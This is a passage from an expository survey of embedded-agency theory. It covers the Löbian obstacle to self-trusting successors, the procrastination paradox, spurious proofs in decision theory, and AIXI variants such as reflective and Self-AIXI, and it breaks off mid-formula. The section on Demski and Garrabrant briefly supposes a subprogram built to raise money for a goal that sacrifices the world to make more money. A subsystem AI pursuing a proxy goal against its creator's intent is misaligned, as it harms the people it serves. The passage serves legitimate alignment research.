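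Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. The machine can't prove that a new machine with the same proof system is consistent, or that its present one is. If the present machine were inconsistent, it might accept a faulty proof that happened to recommend the best possible behaviour, so it can't rule out that continuing unchanged would turn out best. Schmidhuber's lever example may escape this problem. If no behaviour could earn more than pressing the lever at once, and any delay loses reward, the machine might be able to prove, without relying on its later proofs, that it should start now.

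### The procrastination paradox

We can't safely avoid the obstacle by giving the agent an axiom that its own proof system is sound. Löb's theorem implies that the system with this axiom would be inconsistent, so the agent could prove that any action was acceptable. Fallenstein and Soares also show this problem with an example that doesn't need the theorem.

An agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Its default is to press the button now, which has a utility of 1. Its only alternative is to do nothing, which leaves it with the same code in the same situation at the next step. If it trusts its own future proofs, it can reason as follows:

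1. If I do nothing now, then at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that doing nothing is still as good as pressing it.
2. If I press it then, the utility is 1.
3. If I have such a proof, its conclusion is true, so the utility is still 1.
4. Doing nothing now is therefore as good as pressing the button.

The verifier accepts this proof, and the agent does nothing. At the next step the agent is in the same position and the verifier accepts the same proof, so the agent never presses the button.

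A penalty for delay would make step 2 fail, because pressing the button later would be worth less, but the proof system could still prove anything.

An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom can't justify step 3, so it presses the button immediately. The obstacle that blocks safe rewrites also prevents procrastination, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that solving either problem must not bring back the other. They think the problem goes beyond formal proof, because a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed has almost the same paradox.

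### Trusting a weaker system, or a limited kind of statement

A partial solution is to use a series of proof systems. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, let $T_1$ be ZFC with an axiom that $T_0$ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$.

| Agent's proof system | Can it approve a successor of the same design? | When does it press the button? |
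|---|---|---|
| A system that assumes its own soundness | Yes, any number of times | Never |
| ZFC | Not by the general argument | Immediately |
| $T_7$, with each successor one level lower | Up to seven times | After at most seven delays |

Each rewrite leaves the agent with a weaker system, and at $T_0$ it is stuck.

Fallenstein and Soares find another construction more promising, an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each one trusts the *next*, so the agent never runs out of rewrites. But the trust covers only statements that something holds at every step, where a computer can check each step, such as "the system has not destroyed the world by step $n$" for every $n$. It doesn't cover a promise to press a button eventually, because no finite number of steps can show that the agent has broken it.

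An agent can use this limited trust to pursue some ordinary goals. If later utilities count for less and less, a finite number of steps is enough to expose any false claim that one plan is at least as good as another. Fallenstein and Soares rewrite the comparison between plans as a claim of this kind, so the agent can trust its successors' proofs about it.

Other proposals change what the agent may do or believe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting a second agent think but not act, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the rules for belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. Its agents never believe contradictions, but they don't always know whether they know something. This removes the logical obstacle, but an agent would still need a separate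 argument that a particular successor was safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers programs that estimate quantities from arguments and revise the estimates when they find better arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to these programs, and the paper considers it plausible that they could trust themselves.

### Learning about a universe that runs the learner

An agent that never rewrites itself still has to learn about a world that contains it. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, compares this with the prediction problem that Solomonoff solved for a learner outside its environment. Stating Solomonoff's problem requires a set of possible environments, a way to score predictions, and a weight for each environment. Soares argues that all three are hard to specify for an embedded learner.

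- **Possible environments.** Solomonoff includes every computable environment, but most of them don't contain the learner. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for an environment to contain a particular algorithm. The set should also include the real world, even if our present physics is wrong.
- **Score.** An embedded learner could improve its predictions by building a new sensor or by making its surroundings more predictable. It's unclear whether it should get credit for this.
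- **Weights.** Simpler environments should presumably have more weight, but this requires a measure of simplicity for whatever counts as a possible reality.

The amount of computation the learner needs causes another difficulty. Suppose it considers 1,000 programs as candidate environments and runs each for up to 1,000 steps before every prediction. It then needs about a million steps per prediction, and so does any environment that runs it. None of its candidates can run for that long, so the learner assigns zero probability to every world in which it could exist.

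Its predictions might still be good. *Embedded Agency* notes that Bayesian predictions are never much worse than those of the best candidate, even if all the candidates are false. If a candidate starts with a weight of 1/8, the learner's total loss, measured in bits, exceeds that candidate's by at most 3. But the learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever. The known guarantees about AIXI's *actions* also assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the candidates.

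Soares points out that Orseau and Ring's definition doesn't help here, because it starts from probabilities $\rho$ that already represent our beliefs about the environment. It doesn't explain how to form those beliefs from inside the environment.

Soares's other problem is how to score an agent's actions within its world. He illustrates it with a game in which thinking gives off heat, similar to the one Wyeth and Hutter later used. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can take one, or it can crack the box open with a long calculation and take them all. If the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes.

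An agent that already had the answer in memory might stay cool and get ten prizes, while one that had to calculate it would get none. To score the agent's choice, we have to decide which actions it could have taken on its actual hardware.

We also need to identify what the goal refers to. Suppose an agent is scored on how much diamond it makes, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the environment is an unfamiliar program that simulates quantum physics, someone has to find the atoms in it before counting the diamond. Orseau and Ring's utility function can depend on the whole environment, but the designer still has to define diamond in terms of the environment's bits.

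### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency*, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant first published online in 2018 and later revised, uses two imaginary characters to present these difficulties. Alexei, who represents agents like AIXI, is playing a video game, while Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four groups.

| Problem | Alexei's situation | Emmy's situation |
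|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | The game responds to every possible series of button presses | Her decision is a fact about the world, and she will make only one |
| Embedded world-models | He can hold every possible game in his head | The world is larger than she is |
| Robust delegation | He stays the same | She can change herself or build a successor, and must ensure that it pursues her goals |
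| Subsystem alignment | He can treat himself as a single, indivisible thing | She is made of parts, and one part may work against the rest |

The Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox are problems of robust delegation, and Soares's learner faces a problem of world-models. Subsystem alignment would fail if an agent that wants to save the world created a program to raise money for that goal, and the program sacrificed the world to make more money. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the four groups overlap.

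"Embedded Agency" says that Emmy, its example of an agent that is part of its environment, can't have a complete model of herself because the model would have to be as big as she is. A reader of the online version objected that a fractal contains exact miniature copies of itself. Another reader replied that this works only for infinite sets, whereas a computer has finite memory.

### Five dollars or ten?

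Their main example for decision theory is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own program and the program of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10.

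If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the 5, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent will find a proof and take the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
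4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but the agent has misused the result. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, so it doesn't show what would happen if the agent did.

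The choice is easy from outside. Orseau and Ring's method would give this program a value of 5 and one that always takes the 10 a value of 10, so it would select the second. But whoever makes this comparison has already separated the agent from its universe, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work, whereas the agent itself has to make the comparison from inside.

The example is admittedly slightly rigged, because the program looks only for reasons to take the 5. A fairer agent could search proofs from shortest to longest and use the first one it found about both bills. In this simple universe, it would take the 10. But if the universe's program were harder to analyse, the genuine proof would become longer, while a spurious one might stay short.

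Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem either, if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a version of Löb's theorem for length-limited proof searches to a case where the circular reasoning helps. Each of two copies of a program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. With a high enough limit, both find a proof and cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the proof length needed for such arguments as an open problem.

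### What would happen if I did something else?

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. It usually evaluates an action by calculating the expected utility given that it takes that action. If the agent knows it won't take the 10, taking it has probability zero, and the calculation requires dividing zero by zero.

If the agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, the calculation becomes possible, but its result may not be sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that would take the best action only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going left earns 5 and going right earns 10, but a damaged agent then loses 100 through other malfunctions. If the agent goes right only when it is damaged, the expected utility given that it goes right is −90, so it keeps going left, even though it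 would earn 10 by going right undamaged.

The agent could instead try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would then learn that taking the 10 pays 10. But *Embedded Agency* points out that taking an action occasionally at random may have different consequences from taking it regularly. An employer who can read a security guard's code might overlook a rare, random theft but refuse to hire a guard who steals on purpose.

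Causal decision theory, the standard academic approach, changes the agent's action in a model of the world and holds fixed everything the action doesn't cause. This gives the right answer for the two bills. But it requires someone to pick out "the action" among the transistors that produce it, and it goes wrong when the world contains a copy of the agent.

Soares and Fallenstein show this with two identical programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other program cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $2p$ and defecting earns $2p+1$, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. But the programs always make the same choice, so each gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

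They propose imagining a different output for the *algorithm*, wherever it runs, so that both copies change together. They know of no fully satisfactory way to formalise this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a related approach, in which an agent that considers an action it would never take infers that it must be in a different universe. The result depends on which universes someone specifies as allowed, for example only those in which two copies act alike.

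Another idea is to build an agent that defies a proof about its own action. If it took the 10 whenever it proved that it would take the 5, the spurious proof would fail. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) warns that this leads to a different puzzle, called the troll bridge. A troll will blow up a bridge if inconsistent reasoning leads the agent to cross it. The agent uses an argument based on Löb's theorem to prove that crossing would cause an explosion, so it never crosses, even though the bridge is safe.

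### How sure can an agent be about itself?

The spurious proof requires the agent to be certain about its own program. A reader of the online version of *Embedded Agency* objected that such certainty "would seem dogmatic" in an embedded agent. If Emmy isn't sure what her code is, she can't be sure that taking the 10 would be a mistake, and she has a reason to keep investigating until she finds that it pays 10.

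Demski and Garrabrant had considered a similar reply, that an agent can't be certain about its hardware. They answer that an agent which is 95% sure it faces this exact problem can still go wrong within that 95%. The cosmic ray case shows how doubt can also produce bad predictions. But neither answer shows that an uncertain agent *must* take the 5, so the objection does weaken the example as a prediction about real machines. Demski and Garrabrant use the example instead to show that we lack a theory of how an agent should evaluate actions it won't take, even when it has full information and only has to choose the larger sum of money.

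Another reader suggested a weaker logic in which a false condition doesn't make an "if" statement true. This would block step 3 of the argument, but the agent would still need a way to work out what it would get by taking the 10.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects more broadly to agents that rely on proof. It calls logical certainty "an illusion", because such agents still have to assume how probable their observations are and how reliable their memory is. Hibbard concludes that their proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares could reply that they recommend proofs mainly for source code, which is a mathematical object. But an embedded agent's code is also stored in physical memory, so even if a successor's program is proved safe as written, the environment may alter the program or run it incorrectly.

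## Can AIXI be changed so that it treats itself as part of the world?

One way to build an agent that reasons about itself is to keep AIXI's method, Bayesian prediction with a universal prior, and have the agent predict itself as well as its environment. This is difficult because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

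### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can compute estimates of their probabilities that never fall and that approach the true values. For example, suppose we want the probability that a program fed with coin tosses prints a 1. We can try more and more sequences of tosses, run the program for longer and longer, and add up the probabilities of the sequences that have produced a 1. The total might rise from 0.3 to 0.45. It never falls, but we may never know whether it will pass 0.5.

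AIXI's mixture of environments is also lower semicomputable, but its choice of action is not, because AIXI has to compare the values of its actions while the estimates of those values may all still be rising. If the estimate is 0.45 for going left and 0.44 for going right, right may later overtake left. Limit computability is a weaker property that requires only that the estimates approach the true value. They may rise and fall on the way, and nobody knows how close they are at any moment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, AIXI lacks even this property, although a version that accepts any nearly optimal action has it.

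Realizability is the condition that the process generating the history is among the agent's hypotheses. In the ordinary loop, AIXI predicts only percepts, so the condition holds whenever the environment is computable. It fails if the environment contains another AIXI, because that agent's choices affect the percepts, or if AIXI tries to predict its own actions.

We can't solve this by adding the missing policy to the list. Suppose two players each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each works out the best response to that list. If the first player's best response is missing from the second player's list, we can add it. But this changes the second player's beliefs and may change its best response to one that may be missing from the first player's list. Adding that policy can change the first player's best response, and so on.

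We need a list of policies that already contains the best responses to itself. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed this as the "grain of truth" problem in 1993. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe a small list that works. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each policy on the list cooperates until a certain round or until anyone defects, then defects for ever. Whatever weights a player gives these policies, some policy on the list is a best response. For decades, researchers knew how to do this only for small lists, and several of them proved that particular kinds of large list were impossible.

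### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to include AIXI in its own predictions is to treat the whole history, both actions and percepts, as one sequence and predict it with one universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI.

Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ now gives a probability to the agent's next action as well as to the next percept. Write $\xi_U$ for the mixture of all these hypotheses and $w_i$ for the prior weight of $\nu_i$. Joint AIXI's prediction after action $a_t$ is

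$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t), \qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

Wyeth and Hutter's printed formula for the new weight leaves out $w_i$, but their derivation requires it. In AIXI, only percepts change the weights, but here actions do too, because a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the action taken a high probability.

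An agent's own actions therefore become evidence about the world. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In the good world, it presses left with probability 0.8 and gets a reward of 1 whichever button it presses. In the bad world, it presses left with probability 0.2 and always gets 0. If the agent presses left, the weight of the good world rises to 0.8, and if it presses right, it falls to 0.2. Joint AIXI expects a reward of 0.8 from left and 0.2 from right, so it presses left, although the buttons have no effect on the reward. AIXI would expect 0.5 from either.

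Choosing the action that would be the best news is called evidential decision theory. It looks foolish in this example, but it can help when the world contains copies of the agent. Joint AIXI uses its predictions of its own actions only in this way. When it plans, it picks the best action at every future step, as AIXI does, instead of predicting what it is likely to do.

### An environment that copies the last action

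Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictions in a simple environment where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does, because the copying environment has a positive prior weight and always predicts the reward correctly.

Joint AIXI's mixture can fail to learn the copying environment. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct reward keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed amount, however much evidence accumulates. If the shortfall were 0.1 each time, the probability of all the correct rewards together would be at most about 0.35 after ten such steps and about 0.005 after 50. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this combined probability tends to zero. In AIXI's mixture, it never falls below the prior weight of the copying environment.

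The joint mixture is vulnerable because its hypotheses must also predict the agent's actions. A hypothesis that includes the copying rule can lose weight to one that omits it, if the second happened to give those actions a higher probability.

Normalising the predictions removes this failure. It divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of these probabilities, which may be less than 1 because $\xi_U$ is a semimeasure. If the mixture assigns the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, normalising raises the correct reward's probability to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture eventually predicts every deterministic environment correctly, for any sequence of actions, as long as the interaction never ends.

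In the copying environment, the original mixture therefore doesn't keep predicting the wrong reward, so the probability it doesn't assign to the correct reward must be missing. If we read missing probability as a chance of death, as we can for AIXI, joint AIXI's mixture repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to the agent dying at the next step, even though the environment never harms it.

Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also mention another mixture, in which a hypothesis predicts both actions and percepts but gains or loses weight only through the percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so it would learn the copying rule. They don't analyse an agent that uses it.

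Both theorems let an adversary choose the actions. The negative theorem doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly, since its own policy may never produce the actions that mislead it. Those actions can't follow any computable pattern. If joint AIXI settled on always outputting 1, which earns the most reward, its history would be computable and its predictions would become accurate. Nobody has proved that it would settle on this. Accurate predictions about the actions it takes still wouldn't guarantee good choices, because it also has to judge the actions it doesn't take.

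### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

Another solution is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until the agent belongs to it. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle for this purpose. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer on its own. The best-known example determines whether any given program will ever stop. It can't do this for programs that use the oracle, so those need a second, more powerful oracle, and so on without end.

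A reflective oracle avoids this sequence by answering questions about programs that use the *same* oracle. A program can ask whether program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the only case where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

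Programs can still use the oracle to find a probability to any precision. A program first checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then compares it with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. Ten queries narrow it to an interval about 0.001 wide.

Some programs never produce an output. Suppose that $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle then has to divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so it treats the probability of a 1 as some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.7. Because the definition doesn't specify which number, programs can't simply use the oracle to find out whether other programs stop.

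Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some of them are limit computable, so an ordinary program can approximate one, although it can never compute how good its approximation is.

### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI applies AIXI's method to environments that programs with a reflective oracle can produce. Such programs can also compute the mixture of these environments and the agent's choice of action. If one action is better, the oracle can identify it, and if two are equally good, the agent may choose between them at random. Ordinary AIXI's environments can't compute its choice of action, because comparing actions takes more computing power than they have.

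An environment that contains a reflective AIXI is therefore another program with access to the oracle, and it has positive weight in the mixture. Two reflective AIXIs can each consider the possibility that the other is a reflective AIXI and learn to predict it.

Wyeth and colleagues use this to solve the grain of truth problem for a very large set of policies that includes every computable one. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither program ever finishes, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Each player can instead ask the oracle for the probability that the other will show heads.

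If Bayesian players with suitable beliefs repeat a game whose rules they know, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In matching pennies, this means showing heads about half the time, although Bayesian reasoning does not require the players to act randomly. The 2016 paper had not fully proved this result for Bayesian players.

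Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling for players who don't know the rules either, so each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. They prove that in any computable game, the probability that each player's policy is close to a best response tends to 1.

These results assume that all the players use the same oracle. A game may have several equilibria, and the shared oracle gives the players consistent expectations about one another. Real agents would have to develop those expectations in some other way.

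Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. A reflective oracle can be limit computable, so the agent has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for its current best answer. In this respect, reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than AIXI. But the agent still has unlimited computation, so it's unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

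### Self-AIXI: predicting what one will do next

Reflective AIXI can recognise agents like itself in the environment, but it doesn't need to predict its own future actions, because it plans them. Catt and colleagues describe an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its future actions instead of planning them. It has one mixture over environments, as AIXI does, and another over policies that it might be following. Percepts change the weights in the first mixture, and actions change the weights in the second.

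At each step, Self-AIXI picks the action that would be best if it afterwards behaved as it expects to:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t},a)$$

Here $\omega$ and $w$ are the current weights of the policies and environments, and $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t},a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ afterwards. The agent maximises only over its current action, whereas AIXI also maximises over every future action.

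Catt and colleagues wanted to explain why some successful learning programs, such as DeepMind's MuZero, train themselves to predict the moves their own planning recommends. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" proves that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. Choosing the best next action can't be worse than doing what the agent predicted it would do. As its predictions of itself improve, the gain from this choice shrinks to zero. If no single change of action would help, the whole policy should be close to optimal.

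One of the proof's two assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the set of policies it considers, which is another realizability assumption. Catt and colleagues left choosing this set to future work. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to supply a suitable one, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently reached a similar result.

The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", limits how badly the agent may expect to behave after actions it would not normally take. They conjecture, but do not prove, that Self-AIXI meets it. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that making this assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives the example of an agent on an island.

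The agent wants to reach another island, and it swims very well. But once in the water, it could choose to sink. Suppose staying earns 0.6 at every step. Jumping in earns 0 at that step. After that, swimming earns 1 at every step and sinking earns 0. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, and a choice's value is the average of all future rewards with these weights.

| Option | Value if the agent is sure it will swim | Value if it gives itself an even chance of swimming |
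|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Jump in | 0.9 | 0.45 |

AIXI jumps because it assumes it will make the best choice once it is in the water. Self-AIXI may stay out of the water if it doesn't trust itself to swim, and if it never jumps, it may never learn that it would have swum.

The assumption rules out this case. The best plan is worth 0.9, so the agent falls 0.3 short by staying. In the water, it expects 0.5 when swimming is worth 1, a shortfall of 0.5. The proof requires the second shortfall to be less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the first, but here it is about 1.67 times the first.

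### One set of beliefs about agent and world

Self-AIXI has a model of itself, but that model is separate from its model of the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two in what it calls an embedded Bayesian agent. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe", a single process that generates both its actions and its percepts. The agent repeats three steps:

1. It takes an action that looks best under its current beliefs.
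2. It receives a percept.
3. It updates the weights of the universes using both the action and the percept.

The agent updates in the same way as joint AIXI, but its set of universes includes those that contain agents of this kind. If the true universe is in the set, the agent's predictions of its own and all other agents' behaviour become accurate. Every history must also have positive probability so that the agent can evaluate every action.

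An agent can use this model to reason from its own choice to the choices of similar agents. Suppose it plays the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, but isn't sure whether the other player is its twin, an identical program. It gives a weight of $s$ to universes where the two always act alike and $1-s$ to universes where their choices are unrelated. Before it acts, it considers cooperation and defection equally likely for each player. With the payoffs used earlier, its expected results are

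$$\text{cooperate: } 2\cdot\frac{1+s}{2} = 1+s \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 3\cdot\frac{1-s}{2}+1\cdot\frac{1+s}{2} = 2-s$$

It therefore cooperates if $s$ is greater than 1/2.

A universal prior favours universes that contain similar agents, because they are simpler to describe. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it needs little more than 1,000 bits for both, while two unrelated policies of that length need about 2,000. To measure this, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares the weight of a universe with the weights of its two parts, the agent's policy $\pi$ and the rest of the universe $\nu$:

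$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

If the agent's beliefs about the two parts are independent, $S$ is zero, and the agent makes the same choices as one that treats itself as separate from its environment. A positive $S$ lowers the guaranteed limit on the agent's total prediction error by $S$ bits, but in some cases the predictions are no better even when $S$ is large.

When several embedded Bayesian agents interact, each one's policy eventually comes close to a best response under its own beliefs. These beliefs may allow cooperation that a Nash equilibrium rules out. But an agent that accurately predicts what happens may still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Two agents that always cooperate never observe the result of defecting, so their beliefs about it still depend on their priors.

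*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, to construct agents that meet these conditions. The inductor answers questions about the universal mixture rather than about arbitrary programs. These include questions about the mixture's predictions for programs that use the inductor. The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original method because it doesn't have to turn missing probability into arbitrary outputs.

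But all agents that use it must have the same prior, and they can ask only a limited number of questions before each action. They can plan only a finite number of steps ahead and must rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. An agent that plans ten steps ahead may learn to predict that it will keep doing so, which in effect extends its planning to 20 steps and then further. With a reflective oracle, agents can have different priors and plan over an infinite future.

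### When something interferes with the agent's actions

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines a reflective oracle, one set of beliefs about both actions and percepts, and Self-AIXI's method of choosing one action at a time. Its main advantage is that it can learn about interference that doesn't reach it as a percept.

His example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it malfunction. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its later actions from its history, so after seeing itself malfunction in such rooms, it can expect to malfunction there again.

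The numbers from the island example also apply here. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 at every step in the corridor. Entering a room earns nothing, after which the robot earns 1 at every step if it works and 0 if it breaks down. If radiation gives it an even chance of breaking down, entering is worth 0.45, so it should stay outside. The same calculation is a mistake on the island, where the agent controls its later actions. An agent that assumes it will carry out its plans can't foresee this kind of interference, but without that assumption it may be too cautious to discover when it can rely on its later actions.

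The agent can learn about interference only if a program with the oracle could produce it. Wyeth also assumes that the interference gives every action a small chance of occurring, so the agent gets some evidence about each. The history records the action the robot's body carried out, not the one its program chose. If something swapped left and right every time, self-reflective AIXI would keep choosing the movement it wanted and getting the opposite. The version of AIXI that recalculates its past choices could learn to compensate.

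Wyeth tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI performs almost as well as possible if the agent is nearly certain that it will keep choosing the same way. He now marks the theorem as "currently broken", because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it wouldn't take, and he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

He also argues that, with a reflective oracle, having one mixture or two makes surprisingly little difference to an agent. The single mixture includes a hypothesis that behaves exactly like the two separate mixtures combined, and the separate mixtures include the two halves of the single one. Each therefore gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other does. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

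This is consistent with the results about twins. A constant factor matters less as evidence accumulates, but an agent in a single Prisoner's Dilemma has little evidence, so its choice may depend almost entirely on its prior.

An agent that read its own source code might become nearly certain of its next action. Self-reflective AIXI would never have to divide by zero to evaluate the alternatives, because it gives every finite history a positive probability. But Wyeth leaves open what happens when some of these probabilities become extremely small.

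### How the agents compare

The table includes Orseau and Ring's space-time-embedded agent for comparison.

| Agent | Does its own model predict its actions? | Does the environment compute it? | Can the environment modify it? | Is its computation limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No | No | No |
| Joint AIXI | Yes, but its policy is not among its hypotheses | No | No | No |
| Reflective AIXI | No, but it can predict similar agents | No | No | No |
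| Self-AIXI | Yes, separately from the environment | No | No | No |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Yes, together with the environment | Only in the sense that one process generates actions and percepts | No | No, apart from limits on questions to the inductor |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes, together with the environment | Only in the same sense | Its actions, but not its beliefs or its way of choosing | No |
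| Space-time-embedded agent | Only if its program does this | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the environment |

A universe in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* generates the agent's actions, but only with an oracle, whereas a robot's processor uses the same physics as everything around it. The definition also fixes how the agent updates its beliefs and chooses its actions, so nothing in the universe can replace these rules. All the variants of AIXI in the table also rely on an accurate history. If something rewrote the robot's record of its earlier visits, self-reflective AIXI would draw the wrong conclusion about radiation.

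Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computation. An agent that can compute everything at once never needs a calculator or a notebook, so the theory can't explain how an agent should use them. He focuses instead on how an embedded agent with unlimited computation should act, but acknowledges that this question may have no definite answer. In a world with limited computation, every embedded agent is limited too. We could imagine giving the agent and its world more and more computing power, but the result might depend on which grew faster.

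## When is the interaction loop still the better model?

Orseau and Ring concede at the end of their 2012 paper that for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, their framework "might be regarded as a step backward" from Russell's bounded optimality, because it hides the interaction loop and makes the agent's actions harder to reason about. A year later, Orseau told Muehlhauser that embedding was probably not very relevant to applied machine learning, although he considered it very important for research on general AI.

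In the interaction loop, a chess program's move is an action, and a programmer can ask whether another move would have been better. In the embedded model, the move, the half-finished search that led to it and the opponent's reply are all changes to a pattern of bits, so we have to decide which of those changes are the move before we can ask whether it was a mistake.

### What an explicit loop provides

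The loop lets us assign a value to each action. As before, $Q(h_{<t},a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ now and then following a given policy. If $Q$ is 0.7 for one chess move and 0.5 for another, choosing the first raises the expected reward by 0.2. Orseau and Ring's final equation assigns values to the possible contents of a memory block, so we can also compare two later contents. But it doesn't separate differences the agent could have caused from those that came from outside.

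Repeating an action also produces data. An agent that has pressed left 100 times and received 60 rewards can estimate what pressing left is worth without knowing how the buttons work. In the embedded definition, the designers choose the initial program once, so they could learn from trial and error only by running many programs in similar environments.

The loop also gives the agent a reward to learn from, whereas the best program under the embedded definition may never receive its utility as a signal.

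Separating actions from percepts also makes it easier to prove that an agent learns. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a limit on the errors of AIXI's mixture $\xi$ in any computable environment $\mu$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{e_k}\big(\mu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)-\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2$$

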